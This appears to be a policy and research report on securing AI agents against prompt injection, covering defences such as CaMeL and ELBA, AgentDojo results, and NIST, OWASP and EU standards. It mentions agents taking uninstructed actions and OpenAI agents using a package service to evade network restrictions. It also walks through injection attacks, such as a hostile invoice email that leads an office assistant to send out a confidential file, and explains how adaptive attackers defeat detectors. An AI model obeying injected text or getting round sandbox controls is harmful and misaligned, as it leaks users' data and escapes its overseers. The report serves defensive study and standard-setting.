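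Machine-learning researchers train models to give text from emails and web pages less authority than instructions from the user or developer. They also add detectors, often models themselves, that check incoming text or proposed actions. A better model protects every firm that uses it, including firms that would never write a security policy.

These researchers need common tests to measure progress. AgentDojo simulates an agent's working environment and measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how many injected attacks it resists. Its Slack section, named after the workplace messaging service, combines 21 user tasks with five attacks to make 105 test cases. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports that four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI each resisted the attack in all 105 cases, under each of three attack wordings, even with the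 agent's security rules switched off.

That is good evidence that models have improved, but the attacks weren't adaptive. Zhou and colleagues point out that GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated attacker, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. Adding a detector doesn't guarantee protection either. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, attackers can work out how to fool the model and the detector separately, then combine the two methods.

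### Programming languages: make the plan a program

Many harnesses check an agent's commands as text, which is easy to get wrong. In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code let agents run forbidden commands by joining them to permitted ones, because the harness checked only the first command. An agent that can run Python can also open a forbidden file from a Python program, where a filter on shell commands won't detect it.

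Programming-language researchers want the agent to write its plan as a program in a restricted language, so that a checker can determine what each step does and where each piece of data goes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "solution as code" and gives CaMeL as an example.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides tasks between two models, as Willison had proposed in 2023. The privileged model plans the work and can call tools. Untrusted text goes only to the quarantined model, which can't call tools.

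Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to answer the morning's routine messages and send price information to customers who want it. The privileged model sees only this request and might write the following plan:

1. Fetch the new messages.
2. For each message, have the quarantined model decide whether it is routine, name any document the sender wants and draft a reply.
3. If the message is routine, find the named document.
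4. Send the reply and the document to the sender.

An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and labels the data. It labels the invoice email as written by a stranger and the price agreement as readable only by employees. Anything made from several sources inherits the restrictions of all of them, so a draft based on the email and the agreement would be both untrusted and internal.

The hostile passage in the email reaches only the quarantined model. It can't add a step to the plan, such as forwarding the whole inbox, because the privileged model finished the plan before the system opened the email. It can still affect the values the plan uses. If it causes the quarantined model to name the confidential price agreement as the requested document, the interpreter will find that file in step 3. The attack fails at step 4, where the interpreter compares the file's label with the recipient's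 address and doesn't send the file. If a new customer had asked for a price list that the firm had labelled as public, the same rule would have allowed the interpreter to send it.

Without the label and the rule, the interpreter would have attached the agreement. But labels can't guarantee that a reply is true or sensible. The quarantined model might still draft a message agreeing to pay a false invoice, and the plan permits replies to that sender.

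The fixed plan also makes the assistant less flexible. If the quarantined model processes a message that can't be understood without last month's correspondence, the assistant can fetch that correspondence only if the plan already includes that step.

### Letting the agent change its plan

Zhou and colleagues try to recover that flexibility. Their system, ELBA, lets a model read data and then write a new program in response, but checks each program before running it. The programs are in Haskell, a language whose types describe what code may do as well as what kind of data it produces. A program of type "whole number" can calculate but can't open files or use the network. If the model's code for such a program includes either operation, the type checker rejects it and returns the error so the model can try again.

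One example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may only write entries it has fetched from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The file-writing function accepts only data of type "Trusted", and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can produce that type, so a program that makes up an entry never runs. In 100 tasks, an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 citations wrong, while ELBA got none of 925 wrong. The test involved no attacker, so it shows that the same check can also catch a model's own mistakes.

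ELBA tracks information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a running label of everything a program has read. Once a program has read a stranger's message, its privileges drop to the stranger's level, and LIO blocks later actions that need higher privileges. The main agent can keep its privileges by giving the message to a sub-agent and passing on the result without reading it. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, a sub-agent can use tools, but an agent can only give it the same limits as its own or stricter ones.

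Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell enforces for all programs that pass the type check also holds when a model writes some of the code. The proof applies even if the model has been hijacked. It doesn't show that the programmer chose the right property.

ELBA takes about three times as long to run as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model more often. Failed type checks were a minor problem, and models ran out of retries in only 7 of 2,688 runs.

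### What the rules cost

Zhou and colleagues also ran both systems on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without any attack, using the same four models:

| System | Completed per model, rules off | Completed per model, rules on | Total of 84, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 13–17 | 4–6 | 61 → 20 |
| ELBA | 14–18 | 8–10 | 64 → 37 |

CaMeL completed two-thirds fewer tasks with its rules on than with them off, and ELBA completed 42% fewer. Both drops are large, but the comparison between the systems is less certain, because the team that ran the test built one of them and 21 tasks is a small sample. Each system also used rules written for its own mechanism, so part of the gap may come from the rules. Zhou and colleagues suggest standard policies that researchers could run on different agents, which would help separate the effect of the rules from that of the mechanism. The figures also don't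 show the full effect of CaMeL's design, because it keeps the two models apart even with its rules off.

The rules made no measurable difference to security at first, because the models had already resisted every attack. The researchers then simulated a much better attacker by altering ELBA so that whenever a sub-agent received text containing an injection, it got the attacker's instructions as its whole task. They ran each model through 735 such cases. Without the rules, 16–42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and the models completed 67–76% of the user's tasks. With the rules, no attacks succeeded, but the models completed only 40–48% of the tasks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 29 successful attacks with the rules on, but the researchers checked each one and found that the agent had only opened a harmless web address.

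### Is a lower success rate security?

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, are concerned with agents in scientific research. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, they argue that a system that usually follows its policy is not secure. A 5% attack success rate is little comfort, they say, when a single success can leak someone's credentials.

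They support this with a theorem. If a system decides from content alone which text counts as a command, some attacker's text will pass as a command with a probability above zero. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish how far above zero. It applies equally to a defence that fails once in ten emails and one that fails once in a billion, and a firm would care a great deal about the difference. For the firm with the office assistant, cutting the rate from 5% to 1% saved $80,000 a year, which a machine-learning researcher could fairly call better security.

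Measuring the failure rate is harder. Even if a model resists all 105 independent attacks in a test, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. For this firm, which receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, that would mean 28 successful attacks and a loss of $56,000. The calculation also assumes that real attacks succeed no more often than the test attacks, but real attackers can look for a model's weak points. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise argue that if a monitor that relies on a language model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can concentrate on the remaining 1%.

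A guarantee avoids this problem, but it holds only if the monitor works, every action passes through it, and the policy forbids the right things. The rules also block some legitimate work. Suppose strict rules send half of the firm's messages, both hostile and honest, back to the clerk, who falls for 0.5% of the hostile ones. The clerk's mistakes would cost $5,000 a year. If the rules covered every costly action, the firm would lose nothing on the assistant's half, so its total loss would be $5,000 instead of the $20,000 it expects at a 1% success rate. But it would have to pay someone to answer half of its mail.

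Firms can combine methods. Claude Code, for example, now uses permission rules, an optional sandbox and a model that assesses proposed actions. Strict rules can also approve clearly safe actions automatically, so people have fewer requests to review.

### What each approach leaves unsolved

The security and programming-language approaches both need a policy, and policies for agents are hard to write. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. Its permissions should change,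 but by then its input may already contain hostile text from the page.

"Answer the routine ones" is harder still, because no formal rule defines "routine". Ideally, the formal policy and the user's words would agree about every action in every situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is too ambiguous. Existing tools mostly use a language model to translate the request into a policy and don't verify the result. The monitor enforces that policy without fail, even if it is wrong.

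Labels have a similar problem, because when a model combines several sources, nobody can yet tell which of them influenced its output. The safe course is to give the output the labels of all its sources, but then restrictions accumulate until everything carries all of them. An assistant that has put the whole inbox and one confidential file into the same model input could then send nothing to anyone outside the firm. Researchers are looking for more precise methods, such as removing one source and seeing whether the agent's action changes.

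The fields also use words differently. Siu, He and colleagues (*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, 2026) criticise a definition of prompt injection that several tests have adopted. The definition counts any instruction in the data an agent reads, which could include a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F. Bhattarai and Vu use "alignment" for training a model to have good aims, and insist that alignment is not security, while Siu and colleagues use "task alignment" and "action alignment" for two of the properties that make an agent secure. A standard that required "alignment" would therefore mean different things to the two groups.

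Even product names collide. Two open-source projects, AGNTCY and BeeAI, each published an "Agent Communication Protocol", and both shorten it to ACP.

### Proposals for a common framework

The research funder Schmidt Sciences, the policy institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks organised a workshop to bring the fields together. The resulting report, *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, June 2025), recommends a common reference architecture modelled on OSI, which divides network communication into seven layers, from the physical cable to the application. Network engineers can use OSI to say where an attack happens and which defence should stop it. A similar scheme for agents would give researchers a shared vocabulary and settle questions such as where an agent's endpoints are.

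Nichols and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with OSI has limits, because an agent's model, memory, tools and planner don't form a neat stack and developers keep adding new parts. They expect experts to compare several rival schemes before agreeing on one, and think adoption may need incentives or regulation.

They also want a standard test environment, a list of each agent's components and a system for numbering versions. A small change to a model's weights can greatly change an agent's behaviour, so without version numbers a buyer can't tell whether a test result or certificate applies to the agent on sale.

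Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked how standards compare with other uses of the field's effort. The study, published in July by a team mainly from RAND and the security company Irregular, began with interviews with five experts and a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas at a workshop and rated the projects' importance. Seven more experts estimated the effort that each would take, and the researchers counted the work already under way. They scored the resulting 68 projects by this formula:

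*Cost-effectiveness* = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Technical standards for securing AI systems ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The published list puts them seventh for cost-effectiveness because it leaves out a higher-scoring project that already appears in the importance ranking. Permission frameworks, which would govern what agents may do in outside systems, ranked third for importance but scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 0.54 for standards. For the formula to produce these scores, permission frameworks must be roughly 25 times as difficult or as crowded as standards, or some combination of the two.

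The importance ranking is sensitive to individual ratings. The researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. If one workshop participant had rated standards 5 instead of 4, standards would have risen to at least sixth place. Irregular sells security assessments and could profit from wider standards. The report discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Nichols and Nevo worked on both this study and the 2025 workshop report, so the two documents' support for standards isn't fully independent.

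Bhattarai and Vu propose stricter standards for science, which they call Agentic Good Laboratory Practice. These would require records of where AI-generated claims came from, audits of tool use and a minimum security architecture. Their reproducibility rules would allow for agents behaving differently from one run to the next.

Bhattarai and Vu set targets for the architecture of no forbidden actions on injection tests, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked and less than a 10% drop in task success. CaMeL and ELBA would both miss the last target by a wide margin on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. That target would also be hard to meet in an office under one of Bhattarai and Vu's sample rules, which requires an agent that has read untrusted text to get the user's confirmation before opening anything confidential. An assistant that spends the day reading strangers' emails could need confirmation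 for nearly every message that requires an internal file.

Siu and colleagues take on the problem of definitions. In their framework, published in March 2026, the same action can be secure or insecure depending on who asked for it, what the user wanted and what has happened so far. They define four properties:

- *Task alignment (T)*: the user's goal is permissible, and the agent's actions so far serve it.
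- *Action alignment (A)*: the next action also serves that goal.
- *Source authorisation (S)*: the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user.
- *Data isolation (D)*: information goes only where permissions allow.

Checking these properties requires knowing which inputs the model treated as instructions, where each came from and whether an action serves the goal. Siu and colleagues call these checks "oracles" because they describe what an ideal defence would know, which real defences can so far only approximate.

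Under this definition, an instruction is an indirect prompt injection only if it fails both S and A. The customer's request for an order number comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the employee's goal, so it isn't an attack. Attaching the confidential price agreement fails both. The distinction is clearer than under the older definition, but a person or model must still judge what serves the goal.

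The general definition of a secure action has a logical flaw. In simplified notation, it is:

*secure* = T and A and (S or A) and D

"S or A" is true whenever A is true, so the source check never blocks anything. Siu and colleagues give an example in which it should. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients for a recipe, and the recipe's web page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. Buying the ingredients with that card serves the user's goal, but Siu and colleagues rightly call it a violation, because only the user should choose how to pay. If a developer implemented the source check as written, it would allow this payment.

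## Which shared standards exist, and what do they require and leave out?

Siu and colleagues' formula is precise enough for a reader to find the mistake in it, but most shared standards for agents in late 2026 are less precise. They list threats or recommend practices, firms adopt them voluntarily, and few include a test that an outsider could run. The more precise standards mainly cover how an agent logs in to other software or how a company tracks its risks, so an AI office assistant could meet both kinds and still send a confidential file to a stranger.

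### Naming a threat and specifying a control

A standard can cover the hostile invoice email in more or less detail. It may only name the threat, indirect prompt injection. It may recommend a practice, such as limiting the agent's access to confidential files. Or it may specify a control, such as requiring the mail tool to block any file labelled "internal" from being sent to an address outside the firm, regardless of the model's output.

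A control that stops the mail tool from sending labelled files to outside addresses can be tested. A tester can bypass the model and instruct the tool directly to send 200 such files, some attached, some compressed and some renamed. The control passes if nothing leaves, and a second tester should get the same result. An instruction to "limit the agent's access" can't be tested this way, because a firm complies whether it blocks one folder or all of them. For a control to be testable, the standard has to specify which component is responsible, when it acts and what result counts as failure.

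A control can pass its test and still not be enough. For example, the mail rule doesn't protect the price agreement if nobody labelled it, or if its contents leave through a web address, as data did in EchoLeak. Lists of threats have an advantage over controls because they can include threats that nobody yet knows how to stop.

### Threat catalogues

OWASP, the software-security non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The entries include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, abusing its identity and privileges, and poisoning its memory. Each entry has examples of attacks and suggested countermeasures. The invoice email would count as goal hijacking, and the file search and reply that follow as tool misuse. The list is voluntary, and OWASP doesn't certify products against it.

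MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a larger catalogue called ATLAS. It copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional computer attacks, and sorts techniques by what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage. ATLAS is a reference work and sets no requirements, but red teams can use it to plan tests, and firms that suffer the same attack can report it under the same label.

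NIST is revising its vocabulary of attacks. On November 9 it released a draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin and four co-authors, and opened it to comments until December 18. The draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. It is meant to give other standards a common language, which would help with disputes such as whether "prompt injection" includes a recipe's baking instructions. But a builder could adopt every definition without changing anything in the office assistant.

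### Scoring the frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) compared 16 security frameworks with a list of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together, to try to measure how much of the range of threats such frameworks cover. The paper was submitted in response to CAISI's request for information.

The researchers first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They then used a generative AI model to suggest threats to each component and connection in it, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A reviewer with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI checked whether the candidates were plausible, and the team revised or dropped those that were redundant or out of scope. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories, such as memory poisoning, data leakage and trust between agents.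 The team scored every framework against every item on a three-point scale and treated an average of 2 as the minimum a framework should achieve.

Of the 16 frameworks, OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the Top 10, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office did best on threats that arise during development and operation. On average, the frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism (agents behaving differently from one run to the next), at 1.231, and data leakage, at 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

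OWASP's 65.3% may overstate its coverage. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which seems impossible if OWASP covers 65.3% overall. The two statements would be compatible if scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just under the expected minimum of 2, and a framework that addressed none of the threats would still get 33%. Rescaled so that no coverage counts as zero, OWASP's figure would be about 48%.

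The choice of threats also affects the ranking. The researchers told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented in NIST's publications. This kept familiar threats off the list, but it also meant that NIST's own documents, and others like them, were bound to score badly. Some entries also overlap heavily. Six of the first entries describe different ways an approval screen can hide what an agent's tools are doing, and a later entry on code suggestions largely repeats one of them. Unless the scoring allowed for this, a framework could get credit several times for one good paragraph about approval screens.

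The authors assigned the scores themselves, and another team that read the same passage more or less generously might give a 1 where they gave a 2. Having independent raters score the same frameworks could show how much this matters. Even if the raters agreed perfectly, their scores would show only that a document discusses a threat. A framework that mentions all 193 threats but specifies no controls could outscore one with a single effective rule about outgoing mail, even though the second would protect the office assistant better. The study is better evidence of where the frameworks have gaps than of which one makes agents safer.

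### The US initiative

In its January 2026 request for information, CAISI asked about three sources of risk: hostile data that reaches a model in training or in use, models with planted backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong goal even though nobody has tampered with them. It also asked how far developers had adopted existing guidelines and whether anyone could reliably undo an agent's actions.

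The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed on February 17, before the deadline for replies. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it has three parts: support for standards that industry writes, support for open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its output as voluntary guidelines to inform the standards companies develop.

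The request drew more than 80 substantive replies. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary by two economists at the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that the most common position was to extend existing NIST documents instead of creating a separate regime for agents. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who took this view. Several respondents, including the Frontier Model Forum and the security company CrowdStrike, argued that at least one fixed rule outside the model must limit what an agent can do. Trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary, and one representing app developers warned that rules written for giant companies would shut out small ones. Princeton researchers argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable.

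NIST published its own analysis of the replies in May as AI 800-5. Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement that agents face new kinds of threat and that security worries are holding back their use. Respondents wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information. AI 800-5 reports opinions and contains no requirements.

NIST's planned SP 800-53 overlay for AI agents would come closest to what most respondents requested, but it is also the furthest from completion. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies use by choice. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system, so one for agents could turn general advice into specific controls that auditors already know how to assess. NIST first proposed overlays for AI systems in August 2025, and its *SP 800-53 Control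 Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents. But NIST's January outline (2026) put the agent volume last of five, with the whole series due to be final in 2027.

The phrase "super intelligence" in that title comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and recent documents call AI agents "SI agents".

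A draft NIST profile takes a broader approach and applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, including agents. It isn't binding either, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat it as a benchmark for reasonable care. A firm that ignored the profile might then have to defend that decision in court.

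### When a hijacked agent is not an "incident"

On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but firms that deploy such agents can also use it.

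Some of the practices are fairly concrete, such as giving agents the least access they need, running them on infrastructure that is discarded after one use, and sending all network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a package service to get around network restrictions. After an incident, the organisation should keep the evidence, strengthen containment before restarting the agent, and notify the government and anyone affected. Outside auditors can take part, but no agency checks whether a company has followed the practices.

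The October practices would not cover the leak of the price agreement. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions resulting from prompt injection therefore count as instructed. Of the risks in CAISI's January request, the practices mainly address misbehavior by a model that no one has tampered with.

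The two are worth separating because an agent that breaks its limits unprompted may need retraining, while a hijacked agent may need a better filter or fewer permissions. But investigators won't always know at first which they are dealing with. If an attacker's email makes the office assistant send out a confidential file and the email is then deleted, the assistant may seem to have acted unprompted until someone recovers the message.

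The leak would still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, because an outsider targeted the firm's information. But Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions of an incident fit poorly when an agent causes harm using access its owner granted. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61, to cover attacks on AI systems and may add a second part on misuse and malfunction.

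Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices also neglect outsiders whom an agent harms, and pay too little attention to records of which identities and access tokens the agent used. One of the ten practices does cover coordination with affected parties, but a company still has to work out from its own logs what happened when someone else's agent broke into its systems. Parnes is an executive at a security vendor and has a commercial interest in better logging.

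### Identity and permission

Logs are of little use if they don't show whether an agent or the person it works for took an action. When the office assistant opens a file through the employee's account, the file server records that the employee opened it. Identity standards would give the agent its own credentials. They separate authentication, which verifies who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines what the requester may do.

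*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to adapt existing identity standards to agents. The main one is OAuth, which lets a program use another service with a limited token instead of the user's password. Other standards under consideration could issue cryptographic identities to running programs, create and cancel accounts across many systems, or update permissions when circumstances change. The paper covers agents inside a company but not those from untrusted outside sources.

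MCP already uses OAuth. Booth and colleagues note that it is the protocol's main method for authorising agents and that the specification follows the draft of version 2.1. In the edition of November 2025, authorisation is optional. Developers who implement it for tools reached over the web must follow several rules:

- When the agent's software requests a token, it must specify the server that the token is for.
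- The server must reject any token issued for a different server.
- The server must not pass the agent's token on to another service.

A tester can check the second rule by sending a server a token meant for a different server and seeing whether it refuses the token. That makes these rules among the most testable in any agent standard. They prevent a malicious calendar tool, for example, from using the token it receives to open the user's files.

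The rules don't specify how much access a token should grant, so a token for "read all files" can satisfy all of them. NIST says companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens, but broad permissions based on a person's role remain common even in modern systems. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, describes the same gap in its reply to CAISI. It says agents and their users expect detailed control over access, while the identity systems companies have installed are still maturing.

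Another difficulty is that most identity standards predate agents. The Frontier Model Forum notes that OAuth and related standards assume predictable software acting for a single person or machine. Booth and colleagues also ask who should be allowed to see an answer that an agent assembles from several sources, since the answer may be more sensitive than any single source.

Their proposal drew more than 600 responses, which NIST turned into ten design principles, published on October 27 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Under these principles, as described in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. A system separate from the agent's reasoning should decide what the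 agent may do, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

Several of the principles are meant to work together to stop a confused deputy, since no single one is enough. They include least privilege and access decisions that always give the same answer to the same request. According to Biometric Update, NIST itself says current technology can't yet fully satisfy all ten principles. NIST plans to build examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide, which would give builders something more definite to copy.

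### Industry guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 covers the whole agent: the model, the surrounding controls, the harness and the tools. It divides responsibility among the organisations that build the agent, deploy it or supply its parts, and the people who use it. For example, the model's developer can train it to resist injected instructions, while the firm that deploys the agent can isolate it and restrict its permissions. Dividing responsibility this way helps with a common problem in the office assistant's case, where the model, the mail software and the file store may come from three companies and each could assume that another has dealt with hostile email.

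The brief is voluntary and describes itself as preliminary. It has no pass mark, and the Forum runs no audits against it. The Forum's members build the most capable models, so they know the problems well. But many already follow the brief's practices, so any marginal effect would probably come from smaller firms. The Forum acknowledges that many agent-security problems still lack standard tests.

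The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit whose security checklist is popular with companies, has released three guides that extend the checklist to language models, agents and MCP. According to Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*, firms can apply the guides without adopting a new framework. The center wrote them with two companies that sell products for securing agents. Those companies have practical experience, but also an incentive to recommend the sort of controls they sell.

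### Certificates and laws

Outside checks are more common among certificates and laws, but what the checkers look at varies a great deal:

| Standard | Author and status | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up; voluntary | Safeguards for agents, covering security, data, safety and reliability | Auditors, along with testers who attack the agent at least every quarter |
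| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies, 2023; voluntary | A system for managing AI risks within an organisation | Independent certification bodies |
| EU AI Act | European Union; law | For "high-risk" systems, cybersecurity appropriate to their purpose | The provider or an outside assessor, depending on the system, with national authorities able to impose fines |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI services | China's cybersecurity standards committee; voluntary national standard since 2025 | Screening of training data and tests of a model's answers | The provider or an outside assessor, with regulators reviewing the results for public services |

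AIUC-1 is the only one of the four standards written specifically for agents, and it is the most relevant to the office assistant because it includes repeated test attacks. Its value depends on whether the testers use adaptive attacks or a fixed list. The company behind it also sells insurance for agents, so it has a reason to want accurate tests: it loses money when a certified agent causes a claim. But it also benefits if buyers come to see its certificate as necessary.

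Auditors certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001 by checking whether it identifies its risks, assigns someone to deal with them and reviews the results. A firm could record that its AI assistant follows the instructions in 5% of hostile emails, decide that this is acceptable and keep its certificate.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how the systems behave. It names attacks such as data poisoning but not prompt injection, and it sets no maximum attack success rate. An assistant that answers routine mail would usually not count as high-risk, but one that sorts job applications would. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The European standards body ETSI has a more detailed, voluntary baseline for securing AI systems, built around 13 principles.

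Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may matter more for ordinary agents. From December 2027, it will require software makers to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, as the NCSC's David C argues, regulators will have to decide whether susceptibility to prompt injection counts as such a vulnerability. Many agents would be kept off the market if it does, but the rule would have little effect on prompt injection if it doesn't.

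China's requirements show that a standard can be testable without covering the relevant risk. The original 2024 version required assessors to put questions to a model and at least 90% of its answers to be acceptable. That is more exact than anything in the Frontier Model Forum's brief. But the questions test for prohibited or harmful content, so a model could pass them all and still follow the instructions in the invoice email.

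### Two standards applied to the office assistant

Suppose the firm's mailbox and file store are both connected to the assistant through MCP, and both follow the authorisation rules in full. The assistant holds one token for reading and sending mail and another for reading files. When the invoice email arrives, the model requests a search for the price agreement. The file server checks that the token is genuine, in date and meant for this server, then returns the file. The mail server makes the same checks and sends the reply, which gives the attacker the agreement even though both servers followed every rule.

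The rules would stop a malicious tool among the assistant's other tools from reusing the token for the file store. But they don't reduce attacks through email, and the firm would still lose $100,000 a year to those on the earlier hypothetical figures. The firm could prevent this particular leak by limiting the file token to a folder of public documents, which OAuth allows but MCP's rules don't require.

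Following the Frontier Model Forum's brief, the firm would start with the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. It might follow the Forum's suggestion to let the assistant send mail only to approved recipients. The model could still obey the invoice email, find the agreement and try to send the reply, but the harness would hold the message because the stranger isn't on the list.

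If 900 of the 1,000 hostile emails each year came from strangers and the other 100 from customers' hijacked accounts, and 5% of each succeeded, this measure would reduce the number of successful attacks from 50 to 5, the same result as with the clerk. This calculation assumes that data can leave only in replies, so the firm would also have to deal with the route that EchoLeak used. The Forum describes systems that stop an agent from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, which would block an address made up to carry stolen data. In EchoLeak, though, the user's software fetched the address, so the firm would need the same check in that software.

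New customers aren't on the approved list either, so an employee would have to approve each reply to them. The Forum warns that people who face many approval requests may click through without reading. If the employee approves half of the held replies to attackers, 22 or 23 of those 45 attacks succeed, and the yearly loss rises from $10,000 to about $55,000.

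## Do shared tests make agent-security results reproducible and comparable?

The $55,000 estimate assumes that attackers succeed with 5% of hostile emails. To replace that assumption with a measurement, the firm would have to test its assistant or trust somebody else's test. A shared test could help in four ways, each harder to achieve than the last:

- *Rerunning*: an outsider can get the test's code and run it.
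- *Reproducing*: the outsider also gets roughly the result that the original team reported.
- *Comparing*: success rates from different studies measure the same thing, so a buyer can rank the products.
- *Measuring what matters*: a better score means fewer leaked files in a real office.

Shared tests have made agent-security experiments much easier to rerun. They have done less to make the results reproducible or comparable, because an agent's score depends on many things that researchers often don't fix or report.

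### How a common test works

AgentDojo is one of the most widely used tests of indirect prompt injection. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated four settings in which people might use an agent, with working tools and invented data. They paired every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in the same setting:

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
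|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one Slack task, listed on the UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo* page, the user asks the agent to send Alice a summary of an article Bob posted. One attacker goal is to make the agent send Alice a link to a suspicious website. The tester hides the attack in something the agent will read, such as the article. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks in the simulated Slack whether Alice got the summary and whether she got the link. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

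The test produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The third score is the attack success rate. All three are necessary because an agent that refused to do anything would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score.

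In the first results, every model completed fewer than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% with a detector added. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo to change as others added tasks, defences and adaptive attacks, since it is easy to build a defence that stops one known attack and little else.

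### The retest of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, took up that invitation in January 2025. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs in the attack scenarios and connecting AgentDojo to Inspect, the UK institute's software for running evaluations. They also added more damaging attacker goals, such as making the agent download and run a program from an unknown website, or email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The modified code is public as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

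The institute then worked with UK red teamers on new attacks against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some of the Workspace tasks and tested them on others, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks its designers had seen. This was the test in which the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. CAISI reports that the attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests real attackers may not need to know much about a victim's software.

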